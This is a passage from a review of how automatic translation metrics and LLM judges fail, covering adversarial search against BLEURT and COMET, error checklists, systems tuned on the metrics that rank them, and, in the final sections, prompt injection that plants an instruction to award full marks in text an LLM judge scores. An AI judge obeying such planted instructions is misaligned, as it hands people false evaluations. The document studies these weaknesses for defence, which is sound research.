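The attacks on BLEURT produced the strangest text. One sentence was about an ice hockey player who was absent from the NHL for more than two months. Its original machine translation was clumsy but readable and scored 0.57. The search replaced it with a string that begins "succinimid Badajoz hootchie-kootchie cheongsam NHL" and ends in "months", which scored 0.85. Jon and Bojar note that BLEURT seems to give higher scores to unfamiliar and foreign words, some of which had got into their English word list by accident.

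This result casts doubt on BLEURT's apparent reliability for English in Yan and colleagues' training experiment, because Jon and Bojar's outputs are all in English. A translation model almost never produces words like "succinimid", so training would be unlikely to reveal that they score well, whereas a genetic algorithm can take them straight from a dictionary.

BLEU and chrF did about as badly as BLEURT. The search can earn credit for overlap by copying words from the reference, and still scatter junk among them. Word-overlap metrics give little credit to unrelated text, but this does not stop an attacker who knows the reference.

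Jon and Bojar conclude that COMET-22 and UniTE are particularly robust, which overstates the case for COMET-22. At $w = 0.1$, all 50 of the outputs they checked contained serious new errors. Only 38% counted as adversarial, because the search had given up some of COMET-22's score to lower the other metrics' scores. The runs between the two extremes look worse for COMET-22. At $w = 0.05$, its average score was 0.828, above the 0.794 of the original translations, while BLEU had fallen from 39.9 to 12.3. Nobody checked these outputs by hand, but they are unlikely to be good, since they overlap so little with the references and were evolved from much better translations.

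UniTE was more robust. Even at $w = 0.1$, every output scored higher than the original translation, and 56% had no serious new error. The comparison still favours UniTE somewhat, because the metrics have different scales. The search could raise UniTE scores by about 0.5 but COMET-22 scores by less than 0.1, so the same $w$ gave the control metrics much less influence when UniTE was the target.

### Searching for the opposite fault

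Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, also edited translations automatically, but mostly found that metrics penalised the edits too heavily. They attacked BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET by running four programs on 19,000 German–English outputs from three years of WMT. Two programs replaced words, one deleted words, and one altered characters. An edit counted only if it lowered the metric's score by more than one standard deviation while leaving the text nearly as fluent as before, as measured with the language model GPT-2.

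Huang and Baldwin collected human ratings for 2,800 pairs of original and edited translations, then compared the drops in metric scores and human ratings for each combination of metric, year and attack. The metric's drop was significantly larger in 25 of the 36 combinations. In one case, a program changed "pot" to "casserole" in a sentence about cooking without an oven. COMET's normalised score fell by 2.44 standard deviations, while the normalised human rating fell by only 0.95.

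This doesn't contradict the other results, because the search discarded every edit that barely lowered the metric's score. If changing a year lowered the score by only a fraction of a standard deviation, that edit could not have entered the data. Selecting edits by the size of the drop also makes a metric look severe, even if it is lenient elsewhere. The experiment shows that metrics sometimes penalise edits too heavily, but it can't show that they do so more often than they penalise them too lightly.

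The same metric can penalise an acceptable word choice too heavily and a wrong date too lightly. Using "casserole" for "pot" replaces a noun, and COMET reacted most strongly to replaced nouns in Amrhein and Sennrich's test.

The attacks' success rates also varied by metric. The more effective of the two word-replacement programs found a qualifying edit for over 98% of translations with BERTScore and BLEURT but for only about 20% with COMET. Deletion worked best on COMET, where it succeeded for just over half of the translations. Character changes rarely worked on any of the three, which seems odd given how much a misspelt noun lowered scores in the earlier test. The limit on fluency probably explains part of this, since a language model assigns a much lower probability to a sentence with a misspelling.

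### Checklists and challenge sets

Unlike search, which finds whatever errors a metric fails to penalise, a checklist tests errors that matter to people. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) wrote 34 templates for changing a correct text, such as inserting "not", swapping a name or jumbling the words. They used the templates to test 25 metrics across six tasks, including translation, summarisation and image captioning. Fifteen annotators said how much each kind of change damages a sentence.

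If $H$ is the human score, $F$ the metric's score (both scaled from 0 to 1), $p$ the original text and $p'$ the altered one, they measured

$$s = \big(H(p') - H(p)\big) - \big(F(p') - F(p)\big)$$

Suppose people lower a score by 0.8 for an added "not" and the metric lowers it by 0.1. Then $s = -0.8 + 0.1 = -0.7$, and the negative sign means that the metric penalised the error too little.

BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, another embedding metric, were among the best at matching human ratings on ordinary output. However, all three penalised negations, antonyms, changed names and changed numbers in translations far too lightly. They differed on other errors, such as jumbled words, which BLEURT and MoverScore penalised but BERTScore did not. In dialogue, none of the metrics properly penalised generic replies, such as a request to repeat the question, though annotators penalised them heavily.

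The measure $s$ depends on scale, so a metric whose scores lie close together will seem to underreact even when it ranks every text correctly. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by checking only the direction in which scores change. A metric fails a test if a damaged set of texts doesn't score below the original set, or if the score doesn't keep falling as the damage increases. Metrics passed most of the tests, and the paper does not list negation among the failures.

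Together, the two studies suggest that adding "not" usually lowers the score, but by far less than it should, as with the swapped numbers at WMT. A test that checks only whether the score falls will miss this fault, although the fault can decide which of two different translations scores higher.

The most widespread failure was on truncation, where He and colleagues cut off the end of a text. For news summaries, BERTScore's F1 did not fall as they cut more, because a rise in precision cancelled the loss in recall. Precision rose because it averages over the words of the summary, and those near the end had matched the reference less well than those near the beginning. Versions of BARTScore, UniEval and ROUGE also failed truncation tests, as did COMET's reference-free variant. Every metric passed on single translated sentences, where the scored text and the reference were nearly identical.

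MAUVE, a metric for open-ended text such as stories, can almost ignore errors at the start of a text. It compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, using a vector that a language model computes at the last token of each text. He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens in each text with random ones. With GPT-2 as the language model, the score fell from 0.961 to 0.949 when the random tokens were at the start and to 0.005 when they were at the end. GPT-2 mostly attends to nearby words, so its vector at the last token retains little information about the beginning. With RoBERTa, random tokens anywhere in the text lowered the score to 0.1 or below.

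Many of these tests damage one thing in a perfect text, which makes the comparison easier than one between two flawed translations. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a challenge set for translation metrics that is closer to real use. Each of its 36,476 examples contains a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one, and the metric should score the good one higher. In many examples, the good translation is also flawed, but less so than the incorrect one. The set covers 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error, from missing characters to mistakes that require world knowledge to spot.

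Metrics can't solve some examples from the reference alone. In one German source sentence, a manager fired "die Bäckerin", a female baker. The English reference has only "the baker", and the two translations have "the female baker" and "the male baker". BLEURT and BERTScore don't use the source, so they have no sound basis for choosing. COMET does use it, but this helps only if it gives the source enough weight. After testing the metrics submitted to WMT 2022 and several older ones, Amrhein and colleagues advised developers to make metrics rely more on the source and less on overlap with the reference.

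### LLM judges on the same errors

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested LLM judges this way in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They collected GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 500 questions and had the same model insert 22 types of error. Students checked every altered answer, which left 1,884 damaged answers and 516 with harmless changes.

The table shows results for GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In the first column, a miss means the score stayed the same after the researchers inserted the error. In the second, the judge saw the original and damaged answers in both orders, and a miss means it didn't consistently choose the original. In the last two columns, the judge had the original answer as a reference and scored the damaged one out of 10.

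| Error | Missed, pointwise | Missed, pairwise | Full marks, with reference | Below 8, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact reversed | 46% | 27% | 0% | 84% |
| Wrong name | 51% | 28% | 9% | 54% |
| Wrong number | 59% | 40% | 8% | 43% |
| Key fact left out | 64% | 87% | 52% | 7% |
| Misspelling | 80% | 93% | 14% | 10% |

Without a reference, GPT-4 Turbo missed about half of the reversed facts and wrong names, and somewhat more of the wrong numbers. It did far better on mathematics problems where the answer miscopied a figure from the question, missing only 14% of these errors, because it could check the figure there. Wrong numbers in factual answers are harder to catch because the judge has to supply the right number itself. COMET, by contrast, had both the source and the reference to compare against, but its scores still changed little.

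The pairwise misses are less serious than they look, because the judge consistently chose the damaged answer for only two of the 483 answers with factual errors. In most of the other misses, it called the two answers equally good or changed its choice when their order changed. The exception was a group of 81 answers that made unjustified assumptions about the request, where the judge preferred the damaged version in 65 cases.

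Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that a simple pointwise prompt works better than a detailed rubric, because GPT-4 Turbo missed 54% of factual errors without a rubric and 73% with one. However, the judge also changed its score more often after harmless changes when it had no rubric, leaving the score alone for 71% of them, compared with 96% with the rubric. The share of harmless changes that left the score alone was therefore higher than the share of factual errors missed by 17 percentage points without the rubric and 23 with it. By this measure, the rubric made the judge slightly better at telling real errors from harmless changes, though the comparison is approximate because the harmless changes came from all kinds of questions. The rubric also used a three-point scale, which leaves little room for a small deduction.

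Judges sometimes described an error in their written explanation but still gave the same score. Counting these cases as detections improved the results only a little.

GPT-4 Turbo noticed far more errors when given a reference, although the criterion was also looser, since a score of 9 counted as noticing the error. The distribution of scores is more informative. With a reference, the judge scored 84% of answers with a reversed fact below 8, along with 43% of those with a wrong number and only 10% of those with misspellings. It sensibly penalised wrong numbers more often than misspellings, whereas COMET, on a different task, penalised a misspelt noun several times more than a wrong number.

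A judge can appear to detect errors well in these tests simply because it rarely gives full marks. When given a reference, Llama 3 70B gave full marks to only 1% of answers with factual errors, but also to only 13% of answers with harmless changes. GPT-4 Turbo gave full marks to 11% and 63% respectively, which makes it a much better judge.

### Which blind spots shrank

It is difficult to say how much of the improvement comes from size. Without a reference, GPT-4 Turbo missed 59% of wrong numbers, Gemini 1.5 Pro 85% and Claude 3 Opus 89%, but their developers have not published the models' sizes. Even with a reference, Prometheus 2, an open model fine-tuned for judging and probably much smaller, gave full marks to 49% or 64% of answers with wrong numbers, depending on the rubric, while GPT-4 Turbo gave full marks to 8%. Prometheus 2 used a five-point scale, on which full marks are easier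 to get, so the difference in ability is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

Newer learned metrics were not reliably better. The 2021 version of COMET chose more wrong numbers than the 2020 version, and Jon and Bojar's search without control metrics fooled COMET-20 and COMET-22 about equally often.

The judges in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and far stronger models have since replaced them, so current judges probably miss fewer errors of every kind. The older judges missed reversed facts, wrong names and wrong numbers largely because they lacked the information needed to spot them, and giving GPT-4 Turbo a reference removed most of this problem.

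Omissions were harder to catch. GPT-4 Turbo gave full marks to over half of the answers missing a key fact, even when it was given the complete answer for comparison, and Prometheus 2 did so for 59% or 72%. Such an answer may contain nothing false, so the judge has to check the reference for facts the answer lacks. BERTScore's precision similarly fails to penalise omissions, which is why cutting off the end of a summary could raise it.

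## Systems tuned on the metric that later ranks them

A metric that barely penalises wrong numbers or missing facts can mislead people even when nobody is trying to exploit it, because developers routinely use metrics to build their systems. They keep only the training examples that a reference-free metric scores highly, train a system to raise a metric's score, or generate many translations and submit the one with the highest score. If they then report results on the same metric, part of the reported score comes from the metric's errors.

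Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this metric interference. Ordinarily, a system produces its hypothesis $h$ without any help from the metric $m$, and the score is $m(x, h, y)$ for source $x$ and reference $y$. Under interference it becomes

$$m(x, h_{m'}, y)$$

where the hypothesis depends on a metric $m'$, which may be $m$ itself or a close relative. The interference is direct when developers use $m'$ to choose among finished translations. It is indirect when $m'$ changes the model's weights, through the choice of training data or through the training signal. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to do more harm.

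### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a system generates 20 translations of a sentence. Their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the metric adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4, so the scores have a standard deviation of 5. If everything is normally distributed, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or 9.3 points. Only part of that lead is real. With $\sigma_q$ for the spread in quality and $\sigma_e$ for the spread in errors, the real share is

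$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2} = \frac{9}{25}$$

so the chosen translation is only 3.4 points better than the average candidate.

Checking with another metric helps only if that metric makes different errors. If its errors are as large as the first metric's and have a correlation of $\rho$ with them, it registers a share of $(\sigma_q^2+\rho\sigma_e^2)/(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2)$ of the original lead. These are the average gains over a typical candidate:

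| | Best of 20 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the metric used to choose | +9.3 | +13.0 |
| Score on a related metric ($\rho = 0.5$) | +6.3 | +8.8 |
| Score on an unrelated metric | +3.4 | +4.7 |
| True quality | +3.4 | +4.7 |

Metrics look better in this example than they do in practice. Selection always raises quality here because the metric's errors are unrelated to quality and the selected candidate is compared with an average one. Developers usually compare it with the output of greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and tends to give better translations than random sampling. Selection has to make up that difference before it can improve on greedy decoding.

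### Better scores without better translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, checked such gains with human raters. They used Gemini 1.0 Pro to generate 128 candidate translations of each passage in 14 language directions. They then used each of many metrics to select one candidate per passage, by MBR decoding if the metric needs a reference and by highest score if it doesn't, and scored every selection with every metric. For six of the directions, raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages, with the same rater marking all versions of a passage.

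The metric scores in the table are averages over all 14 translation directions. MetricX predicts an error score, so lower is better, and MetricX-QE is its reference-free form. XCOMET-XXL and COMETKiwi-23-XXL are large, newer members of the COMET family. The last column gives the number of test sets, out of seven, on which people gave the selected translations a worse error score than the greedy ones. These sets cover English–German and Chinese–English and are divided by direction and type of text.

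| Translation chosen by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF | Worse than greedy for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 | – |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 | 4 of 7 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 | 5 of 7 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 | 6 of 7 |
| COMETKiwi-23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 51.7 | 7 of 7 |
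| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 4 of 7 |

Choosing translations with MetricX cut the predicted error by more than half, but raters saw no such improvement. Selecting with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and for Chinese–English the translations chosen with MetricX were significantly worse. Few differences on individual sets are statistically significant, so the last column is better evidence that the predicted gains did not appear than that selection did harm.

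Kovacs and colleagues conclude that switching to another neural metric doesn't solve the problem. The table mostly supports them, though the bias spreads unevenly across metrics. COMET-22 and BLEURT both scored the outputs chosen by MetricX and XCOMET-XXL slightly below those from greedy decoding, so a developer who checked with either would have had some warning. But COMET-22's own choices scored higher than greedy decoding on every other metric trained on human ratings, so checking with those metrics would have given no warning.

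In one Chinese passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the item is out of stock. The rater gave that translation 10 penalty points for inaccuracy, but MetricX predicted an error of 0.26 for it, lower than the 0.66 it predicted for the correct greedy translation.

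This fits a wider pattern in the ratings. On Chinese user reviews, choosing translations with MetricX lowered the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for inaccuracy from 1.23 to 2.36. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding with a metric like MetricX, which compares candidates with each other and ignores the source, can select a fluent mistake that many candidates share. That can't be the whole explanation, because COMETKiwi does use the source and its choices did worst on these sets. The study used one translation model and one rater per translation, so the figures could easily change with another model.

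### Where the distortion appears

Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern with the translation model Tower-v2 and only 20 candidates. On English–Chinese, using COMET-22 to choose among the candidates raised the COMET-22 score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEURT from 72.9 to 72.6 and chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. According to a published conversion table, when the COMET scores of two ordinary systems differ by as much as COMET-22 rose here, people favour the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. English–Chinese was the only one of the four language directions in which one neural metric (COMET-22) rose while another (BLEURT) fell.

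The distortion is concentrated in a minority of passages, so an average over the whole test set hides it. Pombal and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Tower with its 70-billion version, which is a real improvement, and found that COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of passages. When the improvement came from using COMET to choose translations, the two metrics agreed on about 63% of passages, and on roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Passages whose chrF hadn't changed still gained almost two COMET points on average.

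Filtering training data was less harmful. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, either chosen at random or ranked highest by one of three reference-free metrics. These are the English–Chinese results:

| Training data chosen by | COMETKiwi | XCOMET-QE | MetricX-QE (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 21.7 |
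| COMETKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.2 |
| XCOMET-QE | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 24.2 |
| MetricX-QE | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 23.1 |

Every filter beats random sampling on all four metrics, including BLEU, which wasn't used in the selection. But each of the three filtering metrics ranks its own filter first, so their scores can't show which filter is best. COMETKiwi's filter scores highest on BLEU, though BLEU is a poor measure of such differences.

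Ranking a system with the metric it was tuned on can bias the result, but a metric free of that bias can be too inaccurate to use instead. At WMT 2024, a version of Tower that chose its translations with COMET came first in all 11 language directions according to automatic metrics, but not according to human raters. Pombal and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well different metrics ranked this system against its rivals. COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822, XCOMET 0.820, and chrF, the metric least related to COMET, only 0.596.

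### A winner by metrics at WMT 2025

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the bias in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* by combining different evaluators. For most language directions, they averaged three learned metrics (COMETKiwi-XL, XCOMET-XL and MetricX-24) with two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. Both judges used GEMBA-ESA, a published prompt for scoring translations without a reference. The organisers hoped the judges would offset any advantage for systems that rerank with metrics, but warned that some entrants had used the same prompt as a training reward.

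One of these was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from Tencent. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the system's developers trained it by reinforcement learning on scores from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. The abstract of *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation* (2025) openly lists better alignment with "human preferences and evaluation metrics" as an aim of the method.

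In the 16 translation directions that people also rated, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic evaluation in 15, but human raters put it in the top group in only three (Czech–Ukrainian, English–Italian and English–Korean). They put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group in 14. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), published about two months before the human results, reports first place in 30 of 31 directions based on the automatic ranking.

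The largest gaps between automatic and human scores are poor evidence of interference. On English–Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first automatically, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Several other entries with good automatic scores fell just as far in the human evaluation. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, an error that most metrics don't check for. On English–Maasai, the automatic ranking used only a version of chrF, so training on XCOMET can't easily explain why Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first. Its human score there was 4.8, though the best system scored only 9.8.

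Elsewhere the falls were smaller. People placed Shy-hunyuan-MT second on English–Czech and English–Russian, fifth on English–Icelandic, and between eighth and twelfth on English–Japanese. The separate scores for English–Czech show which evaluators put it first:

| System | COMETKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 (nearer 0 is better) | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
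| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 83.8 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.630 | 0.576 | −6.6 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| Command A | 0.609 | 0.524 | −7.6 | 82.5 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 66.1 |

All three learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT clearly ahead. The two judges, like the human raters, rated it about level with Gemini or slightly below. Laniqo had the second-highest XCOMET-XL score of any system on English–Czech, but both judges and the human raters placed it near the bottom. Tuning on a COMET-type metric would produce this pattern. The judges' scores were therefore much less distorted than the learned metrics' scores here, even though at least one developer had trained on the judges' prompt. The result might have been different if that developer had trained against GPT-4.1 itself instead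 of DeepSeek V3.

Errors in the automatic ranking matter even when human ratings follow, because the WMT organisers used the ranking, as they had in 2024, to choose which systems people would rate. It also remains the official result for the systems left out and for 15 other translation directions that had no human evaluation. WMT kept human evaluation in its general translation task for 2026.

### Judges and their own relatives

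Selecting outputs with an LLM judge can also raise that judge's scores while other metrics fall. Pombal and colleagues repeated their Chinese–English experiment using two small judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to select translations. Selecting with Prometheus 2 raised that judge's average score from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5 but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Selecting with InstructScore had a similar effect, and each judge also scored the translations selected with the other slightly above those from greedy decoding. Nobody rated these translations by hand, so the drop in quality is inferred from the other metrics.

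An LLM judge can also be biased towards a system whose developers never used that judge for selection, because an LLM can write the kind of text it scores. Pombal and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Panickssery and colleagues and by Verga and colleagues, which found that LLM judges tend to overrate output from their own model family, a bias known as self-preference. COMET can't have this bias because it doesn't produce translations.

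*Preference Leakage* (2025) extends the idea to models trained on a judge's output. Developers often use a large model to write training data for a smaller "student" model, then have the large model or a related one judge the result. In the experiments, each judge was clearly biased towards its own students. The bias was stronger for smaller students and some types of question, and was hard to detect on subjective questions. This is indirect interference in Pombal and colleagues' sense, because the judge has shaped the student's weights through the training data.

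The WMT 2025 scores allow a rough check for self-preference, because GPT-4.1 and Command A were both judges and contestants. On English–Czech, GPT-4.1 scored its own translations 7.2 points above Command A's, and Command A also scored GPT-4.1's translations higher, by 6.0 points. On English–Egyptian Arabic, the two gaps were 4.1 and 2.6 points. Any self-preference was therefore small, and GPT-4.1's wider range of scores could account for much of the difference between the two judges. Both judges overrated GPT-4.1 on English–Czech, placing it just above Shy-hunyuan-MT, whereas human raters placed it six points below. A preference shared by LLMs would explain this better than self-preference.

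Shared training data probably causes similar problems for metrics and LLM judges. Most learned metrics are trained on the same WMT ratings and often start from similar encoders, so they share some errors. LLMs from different companies are trained on much of the same web text, and sometimes on one another's output. A judge that rates its own answers may also lack the facts needed to spot its errors. Outsiders can detect the overlap more easily with metrics, because a developer who reranks with COMET knows it and can report it, whereas one who trains on web text may not know which models wrote it.

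Changing the judge is therefore as uncertain a safeguard as changing the metric. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 ranked the self-praising refusals near the top, even though it was not used to train the model that wrote them.

### When optimising a metric does help

Developers tune on metrics because it often works. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge several earlier studies in which raters preferred translations chosen by a metric to greedy ones. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) tuned a translation model on the preferences of a quality-estimation metric, and human evaluation confirmed the improvement. Their method changes the model's weights, so translating a new sentence requires neither the metric nor a search through candidates.

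Although metrics overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT, it was still better than most of its rivals. Human evaluators ranked it first in ten translation directions among entries that met WMT's limits on size and openness, and on English–Czech it beat GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. When a researcher re-annotated 40 English–Serbian documents, counting especially natural passages as well as errors, its translations were among the best three, along with Gemini's and the human ones. WMT did not evaluate a version trained without the metric rewards, so these results don't show how much the rewards contributed to its quality.

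How much a system benefits seems to depend on what it still gets wrong. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that metrics used to help mainly by removing clumsy wording, which was common in older systems' output. Raters preferred Gemini's greedy translations even to the professional references, so there was little clumsiness left to remove, and the metrics' weak penalties for inaccuracy began to matter more. The filtering experiment fits this account, since a small model trained on random data had much to improve. But Kovacs and colleagues tested only one translation model and always drew 128 candidates. Testing the explanation would require human ratings for weaker and stronger systems with candidate pools of several sizes.

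Choosing outputs with several metrics can still improve a strong system when the metrics have different faults. In the same human evaluation, translations chosen with a combination of metrics were significantly better than those from greedy decoding.

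## Instructions hidden in the text being judged

Someone who wants a high score from an LLM judge can add an instruction to the text being judged, telling the judge what score to give. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It doesn't require training a system against the judge or searching for flaws in its scoring.

An LLM judge receives its rating instructions and the hypothesis as one text and may follow a command in either, as the null model showed. A learned metric takes no instructions, so a strange hypothesis can make its score wrong but can't give it a different task.

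### Four evaluators of grammar correction

In *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) attacked trained metrics and LLM judges in the same experiment. A grammar-correction system corrects a sentence with errors, often from a language learner, and the evaluators score the correction against the original sentence, without a reference correction. They designed a separate attack for each evaluator and compared the results with those of ten strong real systems on a standard set of 4,384 sentences.

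SOME combines three BERT models trained on human ratings of grammaticality ($G$), fluency ($F$) and preservation of meaning ($M$). For an original sentence $x$ and a correction $h$, the score is

$$\text{SOME}(x,h) = 0.55\,G(h) + 0.43\,F(h) + 0.02\,M(x,h)$$

Only $M$ uses the original sentence, and it has 2% of the weight. Goto and colleagues scored more than a million correct sentences on the other two parts and submitted the winner, a four-word remark about mild weather, as the correction of every sentence. It averaged 1.013, and the best real system averaged 0.846. (Scores can exceed 1 because nothing caps the models' output.)

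SOME's developers gave meaning a small weight because they found that this worked best, presumably because real correctors nearly always keep the meaning, so $M$ does little to separate good ones from bad ones. In the one example that Goto and colleagues give, the weather sentence scores 0.431 for meaning. If the best system's corrections score 0.9, the weight on $M$ would have to rise to more than a quarter before that system overtook the weather sentence. SOME's rankings of ordinary systems had a correlation above 0.95 with human rankings, so that comparison did not reveal the problem.

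Scribendi, which isn't trained on ratings, gives a correction one point if it is more predictable to GPT-2 than the original and the wording is at least roughly 80% similar. Any other change loses a point. An unchanged sentence gets zero even if it was already correct, so Scribendi rewards needless changes. The attack replaces one word with a more predictable one. It turned the faulty question "You will be interesting in this job?" into "What will be interesting in this job?", which is a different question. Such swaps earned a point on 4,179 of the 4,384 sentences, whereas the best real system scored 2,200 in total.

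IMPARA gives a score of zero unless the embeddings of the original and the correction have a cosine similarity above 0.9. If the correction passes, a second model rates its quality without using the original. Goto and colleagues searched about 3.6 million sentences for the nearest neighbours of each faulty sentence and submitted the neighbour with the highest score. For the question about the job, this was a sentence expressing the hope that a job would be suitable, with a similarity of 0.902. The attack's average IMPARA score was 0.911, compared with 0.763 for the best real system.

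All three metrics measure a sentence's quality and its faithfulness to the original separately, and all three checks on faithfulness were too weak.

| Output | SOME | Scribendi | IMPARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best real system | 0.846 | 2,200 | 0.763 |
| Constant sentence (attack on SOME) | 1.013 | −4,384 | 0.000 |
| One-word swap (attack on Scribendi) | 0.794 | 4,179 | 0.587 |
| Neighbouring sentence (attack on IMPARA) | 0.857 | −3,957 | 0.911 |
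| Injected instruction (attack on the judges) | 0.789 | −4,384 | 0.000 |

The last row gives the scores for an injected instruction. IMPARA and Scribendi gave it the lowest possible score. On SOME, it scored within 0.04 of the weakest real system, but most other grammatical sentences would too, regardless of their content.

### The same instruction for every sentence

The LLM judges see the original and up to five corrections at once, and give each correction a mark from 1 to 5. One version of the prompt shows the corrections as whole sentences, and the other shows them as lists of edits. The attack submitted the same text for every item, which corrected nothing and told the judge to award full marks.

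Goto and colleagues tried this on 400 sentences with three judge models. They turned the marks into a ranking with TrueSkill, a rating method developed for games, by treating each sentence as a match between the systems. The ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Output | GPT-4o-mini, sentences | Gemma 3 27B, sentences | Llama 3.3 70B, sentences | GPT-4o-mini, edits | Gemma 3 27B, edits | Llama 3.3 70B, edits |
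|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best real system | 0.017 | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Injected instruction | 0.121 | 0.230 | 0.278 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.163 |
| Constant sentence | −0.450 | −0.132 | −0.271 | −0.086 | −0.124 | −0.154 |
| One-word swap | −0.163 | −0.008 | −0.045 | −0.012 | −0.027 | −0.029 |
| Neighbouring sentence | −0.214 | −0.023 | −0.101 | −0.064 | −0.071 | −0.040 |

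With whole sentences, the injection ranked first under all three judges. With edits, it ranked first under Gemma and Llama but only seventh of 14 under GPT-4o-mini. The edit format scatters fragments of the injected sentence among other edits, so it is surprising that the injection worked at all.

Goto and colleagues repeated the test on 25 open models, including the same Gemma and Llama. When the judges saw edits, 20 of them ranked the injection above every real system, including all 13 models with fewer than 12 billion parameters and seven of the 12 larger ones. Resistance didn't depend only on size. Llama 3 70B resisted the injection in both formats, but the later Llama 3.3, with the same number of parameters, was vulnerable in both.

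The attack was also less dependable than the main results suggest. Goto and colleagues ran it again on SEEDA, a benchmark with 14 other real systems. The injection came first under two of the three judges when they judged whole sentences, and under one of the three when they judged edits. GPT-4o-mini, which had ranked it first on whole sentences in the main experiment, now ranked it next to last. The judge and the injected text were the same, but the source sentences and the competing corrections were different. Goto and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The judge scores several corrections together, so the quality of the others in the prompt might matter.

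### What failed to transfer

Attacks on one evaluator rarely worked on another. The only exception in the main experiment was the attack on IMPARA, which also beat every real system on SOME (0.857 against 0.846). None of the three attacks on metrics beat any real system under any judge. Another exception occurred on SEEDA, where the one-word swap came first when Gemma judged edits.

Anyone who used two evaluators of different kinds would therefore have caught most of these attacks, so Goto and colleagues suggest combining metrics. But they acknowledge that they built each attack for one target and never tried to fool two at once. Mu and Lim did try that with summaries, writing one passage for each metric. The results show that attacks don't transfer by accident, but someone might still be able to design one that does transfer.

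The injection transferred well from one LLM judge to another. The trigger phrases that Raina and colleagues learned on one model, which contained no instruction, worked much less consistently on other models. This makes sense, since a learned phrase depends on the peculiarities of the model it was learned on, while nearly all chatbots are trained to follow plain instructions. Several LLM judges are therefore likely to share this weakness, whereas SOME and IMPARA have different weaknesses from each other.

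### Optimised and handwritten injections

An attacker with access to a judge's internals can search for a more effective injection. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, used gradients to search for injections for 20 questions, and two small open judges then chose the answer with the injection 88% to 93% of the time. When the injection was a handwritten sentence praising the answer, they chose it only about 10% to 20% of the time.

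But plain handwritten instructions often worked on other judges of that period. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey, describes an experiment in which a direct instruction beat a more complicated attack on all five models tested. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus resisted better than open models did, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still reports success rates of 25.3% to 45.7% against them. Li and colleagues found that Alibaba's PAI platform, a commercial judging service, was also vulnerable.

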